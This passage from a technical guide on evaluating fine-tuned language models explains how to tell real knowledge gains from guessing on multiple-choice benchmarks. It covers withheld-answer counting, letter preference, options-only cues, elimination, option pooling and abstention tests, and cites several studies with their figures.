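The bound depends on a correct count of the base model's withheld answers, and the most damaging mistake is to grade them as wrong. In the example, the base model would then appear to have 60% right, 40% wrong and none withheld. The bound would be zero, and the tester would conclude that all 12 points came from questions the base model had already answered, when at least 4 came from questions it had withheld answers on. Grading the tuned model's withheld replies as wrong doesn't change the bound, which uses only that model's right answers.

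Unreadable replies cause the opposite problem. Molfese and colleagues used a pattern-matching script to extract answers from eight small models' replies to a cleaned version of MMLU. On average, the script found no answer in 0.6% of replies when the prompt fixed the answer format and in 8.2% when the models reasoned first. A tester who counted every miss as a withheld answer would conclude that the second prompt made the models much less willing to answer. But when a language model read the reasoned replies instead, measured accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.3%, so many of the missed replies probably contained an answer.

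Human annotators also need separate categories for replies without a valid answer. Molfese and colleagues' annotators marked some replies "[No valid answer]" and had to record why. The reasons included reasoning that contradicted the final choice, a letter that didn't match the text beside it, an irrelevant reply, a reply cut off by the token limit, and a refusal due to safety concerns or insufficient knowledge. Only a refusal for lack of knowledge clearly counts as withholding, so a tester who keeps just the "[No valid answer]" label can't calculate the withholding rate.

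In Althoubi's records for Google's Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, 7.0% of replies gave something other than one of the listed options, typically a calculated value instead of a letter, while only 0.13% contained no answer. The published accuracy of 35.9% counts the unmatched replies as wrong, and leaving them out raises accuracy to 38.6%.

Scoring software can also count an error label as an answer. One of Bahuguna's scripts counted the label for unreadable replies as a vote. On one question, 33 of the 65 replies were unreadable, so the label won the majority. This changed the overall result by only one question out of 198, but the effect would have been larger for a model with many unreadable replies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose own scoring software once produced a large false gain, recommend scoring the requested answer line first and reporting how often it is missing.

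When some replies remain unclear, the tester can calculate the bound twice, first counting only the clearly withheld replies and then adding those that earned no credit because they had no readable answer. Suppose the base model in the example had 60% right, 27% wrong, 8% withheld and 5% unreadable. The wider count raises the bound from 8 points to 13, more than the whole gain. The tester then can't say that tuning improved any answer the base model had given until someone reads the unclear replies.

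Graders can also disagree about whether a reply is an answer. Moon's main grader agreed with a second language model on this for 97.5% of the replies checked and with a rule-based script for 93.8%, a difference large enough to matter when the base model withholds only 8%. A hand-checked sample allows a correction. If the grader recognizes a share s of the withheld replies and mislabels a share f of the others as withheld, then:

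true withholding rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the measured rate is 8%, but the check shows that the grader recognizes only 60% of withheld replies and mislabels 1% of the others as withheld. The true rate is then about 0.07 / 0.59, or 12%. The bound grows to about 12 points, enough to account for the entire gain in the example.

### Formats with no withholding to count

Probability-based reading and restricted output fix the withholding rate at zero unless "I don't know" is among the options. Without that option, the formula gives a bound of zero, which is true but uninformative, because the format already assigned the base model an answer to every question and left none to be newly answered.

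A forced-answer test has no withholding rate, and the rate from a separate free-answering test can't replace it. The free-answering rate shows how often the base model would decline if allowed to, but in the forced test the base model has already received credit for its lucky and half-informed guesses. Subtracting that rate from the forced-answer gain would therefore remove points that didn't come from newly answered questions.

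## Guessing that leaves no trace in withholding rates

A model that answers every question may still be guessing at many of them. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both answer all 1,000 questions on a four-option test, and both know the same 500 answers. On the other 500, the base model guesses at random and gets about 125 right. The tuned model can rule out two wrong options on each, so it gets about 250 right. Accuracy rises from about 62.5% to 75%. Both withholding rates are zero, so the gain from newly answered questions is correctly bounded at zero, but this bound can't show that the whole gain came from better guesses.

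A model that can't produce the answer can still pick the letter it chooses most often, rule out options that look implausible, or use cues in the options that help identify the answer even without the question. Tuning can change all of these behaviors.

### Preference for a letter

Language models assign some answer letters a higher probability than others even before reading a question. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured this preference in five small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and found that all five favored A. Their control prompt had no question, and every option was the word "choice". They ran it with the letters in all 24 possible orders and averaged the probability of each letter, which separates a preference for the letter A from a preference for whichever option comes first.

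The researchers then split the MMLU questions by correct letter. GPT-2 got almost everything right when the answer was A and almost nothing right otherwise. Mistral and SOLAR were also more accurate when they favored the correct letter, though the differences were smaller. In the two Llama models, the link between letter preference and accuracy was insignificant.

Moore and colleagues built Nvr-X-MMLU, a set of four rearranged copies of MMLU, to separate test-taking from knowledge. In the copy called Nvr-A, the right answer never appears under A, and the other copies exclude B, C and D in the same way. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the four. Random guessing still scores 25%, but a model that always answers A scores zero.

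| Model | Ordinary MMLU | Right answer never at A | Right answer never at B, C or D (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 32.4–33.6% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 34.6–41.7% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5–51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 59.4–62.5% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 57.1–62.9% |

Nvr-X-MMLU removes lucky guesses only from models that favor a particular letter when they guess. Suppose two models each know half the answers. One picks A whenever it is unsure, so it scores 50% on Nvr-A. The other guesses at random and scores 62.5% on every copy. On an ordinary test with balanced answers, both score 62.5%. If tuning only made the first model guess at random instead of picking A, its Nvr-X score would rise by 12.5 points even though it knew no more answers than before.

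Tuning can quickly reduce a model's preference for particular answer letters. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning for the American bar exam greatly reduced Llama 2's preference for C, with its choices nearly balanced after 75 to 125 training examples. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an adapter, trained without labeled answers, that targets the preference directly. Spreading blind guesses evenly over the letters doesn't raise accuracy on a balanced test, but accuracy can rise if the preference had been overriding partial knowledge.

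A tester can look for such habits by moving the right answer to each position in turn. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used this check and found that some models avoided D. The check couldn't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position, because D was always the last option.

Choosing the answer letters evenly doesn't rule out guessing either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a common measure of uneven letter choice is the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is how unevenly the model uses the letters on those questions. With a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 10 points, the measure is 4 points. A model with no skew would score zero even if it changed its answer on 40% of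 the questions.

Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate tracked accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew tracked letter preference, so the flip rate is the better sign of guessing. However, Ok and colleagues also found that combining a model's answers over several orderings of the options lowered the flip rate partly because the combined answers settled on the same wrong option, so a stable answer can still be wrong.

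### Cues that work without the question

If a model beats chance when it sees only the options, something in the options must be helping it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. With the questions hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38.3% of the time. It answered 1,419 items correctly in all eight random orders that Ovcharov tried, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

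Simple rules can't explain this, since always choosing A would score 28.9% and choosing the option with the most words would score 30.1%. A better explanation is that some wrong options don't read like real law. One item is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is performing minor everyday transactions, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the legal phrase. A model that has learned how the law is worded can reject that option without being given the question.

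Ovcharov tried to clean the test by dropping every item that Haiku could often answer with the question hidden. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Ovcharov then placed the right answer under each letter in turn to rule out letter preference. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly it favors one letter. By this measure, GPT-5.6 beat chance by 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models tested stayed within 3.1 points of chance. Llama 3.1 8B's earlier score of 29.2% was above chance only because it answered A on 92% of items and A was correct more often than the other letters.

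A tuned model may therefore extract more from the options than its base model does, and removing the items that the base model can answer without the question won't prevent this. The problem also depends on how the options are written. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions with options such as "i and iii", scores were at chance when the question was hidden.

Models that score well without seeing the question don't always rely on crude shortcuts. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the science test ARC. The researchers then sorted 180 samples of written reasoning by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But in another case, Gemini picked a car engine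 because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and the model no longer succeeded when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or worked out what the question probably was. On ARC, when a model inferred a question and then answered correctly, its version matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. A test might reasonably measure these skills. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat this reasoning as soft evidence even after it passed three checks.

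A tester can run the test with the questions hidden, leaving only the answer options, on the model before and after tuning, and compare the gain with that on the full test. If tuning raises the full score by ten points and the options-only score by one, better use of cues in the options is unlikely to explain the improvement. If both rise by ten points, the tester can't credit the gain to better understanding of the questions. Subtracting one gain from the other would be a mistake, because a model may not use the same cues when it can read the question.

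### Eliminating options

Seeing the question helps a model eliminate options that don't fit it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, estimated the benefit by giving open models the same questions with and without options. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 70% when given four options, if it guesses blindly on the rest. Reasoning models tended to score higher than this formula predicts.

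Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The gap between the two formats may also include right answers that the researchers' pattern-matching script missed in the free-text replies, so it isn't a pure measure of elimination.

Answer pooling, the method in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, makes elimination harder without switching to free-text answers. It puts the options for several questions about the same passage in one list, and the model has to match each question to an answer. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options. A model that recognizes the right answer can still find it, but one that relied on rejecting three weak options now also has to rule out plausible answers to the other questions. The method's "elimination credit"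 is the accuracy a model loses when the options are pooled.

On QuALITY, a test about long passages, the credit was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B. It changed some rankings. For example, gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B 76.6% to 73.1% on ordinary multiple choice but lost 56.2% to 58.3% with pooled options. The longer list doesn't explain the lower scores, because when the researchers filled it with unrelated options, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. If tuning raised a model's ordinary score by ten points and its pooled score by two, most of the gain would depend on having only a few options to reject.

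### Why the classical correction fails

Formula scoring, the classical correction for guessing, assumes that guesses on a four-option test succeed 25% of the time. The two models from the start of this section show what happens when guesses succeed more often.

| | Known answers | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, guessing blindly | 500 | 625 | 375 | 500 |
| Tuned model, choosing between two options | 500 | 750 | 250 | 667 |

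The correction recovers the base model's 500 known answers but credits the tuned model with 167 that it doesn't know. Let K be the number of known answers, U the number of other questions, and g the share of guesses that are right. When a model answers everything:

corrected score = K + U × (4g − 1) / 3

The second term is zero only if g is exactly 25%. If misleading options lower g to 20%, the correction removes about 33 points that the tuned model scored without guessing.

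With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the cleaned Ukrainian items. The corrected score is about 35%, as if the model had answered a third of the questions from knowledge without having read them. A tester who knew g could adjust the formula, but forced answers don't show which replies were guesses.

### Taking away the right answer

If a tester deletes the right option and allows the model to decline, any choice among the remaining options is wrong. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* removed two of the five right answers from each pooled list and told models to write "none" where an answer was missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost the same accuracy on the questions that still had answers, at 75.0% and 75.3%. But Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 27.8% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 69.8%.

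The two models' equal accuracy partly reflects the format. Gemini 3.6 Flash also declined 14.4% of the answerable questions, compared with 4.6% for Flash-Lite. When every right answer was in the list and the models weren't invited to decline, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 87.3% and Flash-Lite scored 78.7%. The comparison therefore shows that the models differed greatly in how readily they chose an answer, but it doesn't show that they knew the same amount.

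Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions three times and kept only those that a model got right every time. They then deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Under the stated scoring rule, a right answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one and abstaining earned zero.

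The six main models still chose a wrong option on between 9.1% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) and 45.5% (GPT-4.1-nano) of the questions they had solved reliably. Blind guessing on the original questions would explain only a small part of GPT-4.1-nano's rate. It scored 78.1% on those questions, and if it had known some answers and guessed blindly among ten options on the rest, only about 3% of its right answers would have been lucky. Partial knowledge could raise that figure, but other explanations for the wrong choices are at least as likely. A model may calculate the right answer, fail to find it in the list, and pick the closest option or assume a misprint.

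The effect of the instructions supports this reading. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9.1% of its reliably solved questions when the prompt included a sentence about what to do if no choice was correct, and on 31.2% when the prompt gave only the scoring rule. Changing the later prompt can't have turned earlier answers into guesses. The test measures how readily a model chooses an option when none is correct, and tuning could change this without affecting how the model answers ordinary questions.

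Deleting the correct option can also leave another correct one in the list. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included both "15:60" and the official answer, "1:04". Kim and Jung excluded 119 questions because of errors or ambiguities of this kind. A tester who doesn't exclude such questions may count correct answers as failures to abstain.

### Answers that change when "I don't know" appears

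Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, look for guesses by asking each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added as a fifth option in a random position. The method keeps the answer if the model picks it both times and counts any change as withholding, on the theory that a model that knows the answer will stick to it.

The researchers tested four small models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They also tuned adapters for two of the models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each benchmark and compared the tuned versions with their base models. Each row of the table sums the published counts over the four benchmarks, which together have 400 test questions.

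| Model | Right at first | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | "I don't know" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 260 | 30 (12%) | 69 (49%) | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 277 | 32 (12%) | 53 (43%) | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 245 | 30 (12%) | 68 (44%) | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 268 | 20 (7%) | 63 (48%) | 0 |

The models chose "I don't know" on at most 2% of the questions but changed 20% to 25% of their answers. A tester who looked only at the withholding rate would have missed nearly all of these changes.

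The gains from tuning also don't seem to have come from unstable guesses. Right answers that stayed the same rose from 230 to 245 for Qwen and from 215 to 248 for Llama. These increases account for most of Qwen's total gain and exceed Llama's. With only 100 questions per benchmark, these differences are uncertain. The tuned models were also trained on questions from the same benchmarks, so they may have become better at handling the format.

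Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal judge the method by "composite risk", the share of questions on which it keeps a wrong answer or discards a right one. Compared with keeping every first answer, the method lowered this risk by 9.75 points for the base Qwen model and 5.25 for the tuned one. For Llama, the reduction was 9.50 points before tuning and 10.75 after. The method therefore still worked on tuned models, but its benefit was smaller after tuning for Qwen and larger for Llama.

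Inserting an option also moves others to new letters, so a model may change its answer without having guessed. The researchers report no control that changes only the order, so some of the switching may come from sensitivity to order and not from the words "I don't know". An unchanged answer doesn't prove knowledge, since the models also kept about half of their wrong answers. If they had picked at random among five options the second time, they would be expected to keep only one in five.

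### Which tests to add

When both models almost never withhold an answer, reordering the options is the best first check for guessing, since it needs no new questions. A tester can rotate the four options so that the right answer appears once under each letter, and count a question as solved only if the model gets it right all four times. A model that always picks A then gets no credit, and independent blind guesses solve only one question in 256 on average. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes an existing version of this check called CircularEval.

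In the example with 500 known answers, this rule would leave the base model with about 2 lucky successes. If the tuned model chose at random between two options each time, it would have about 31, and the gain would shrink from 125 right answers to about 29. But if a cue led the tuned model to the same option in every order, all 250 of its correct guesses would still count.

The next check is therefore to hide the question from both models, especially if the options are full statements that could look right or wrong by themselves. To test for elimination, the tester can ask for short answers if the questions make sense without options, or pool the options of questions that share a passage or topic. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice still predicted free-text performance well when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Having models reason first is therefore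 an alternative that takes less work when free-text answers are hard to grade.

If the tester also wants to know whether tuning made the model more likely to pick an option when none fits, it is worth adding questions with the right answer removed. The tester should report that result separately and not subtract it from the accuracy gain.
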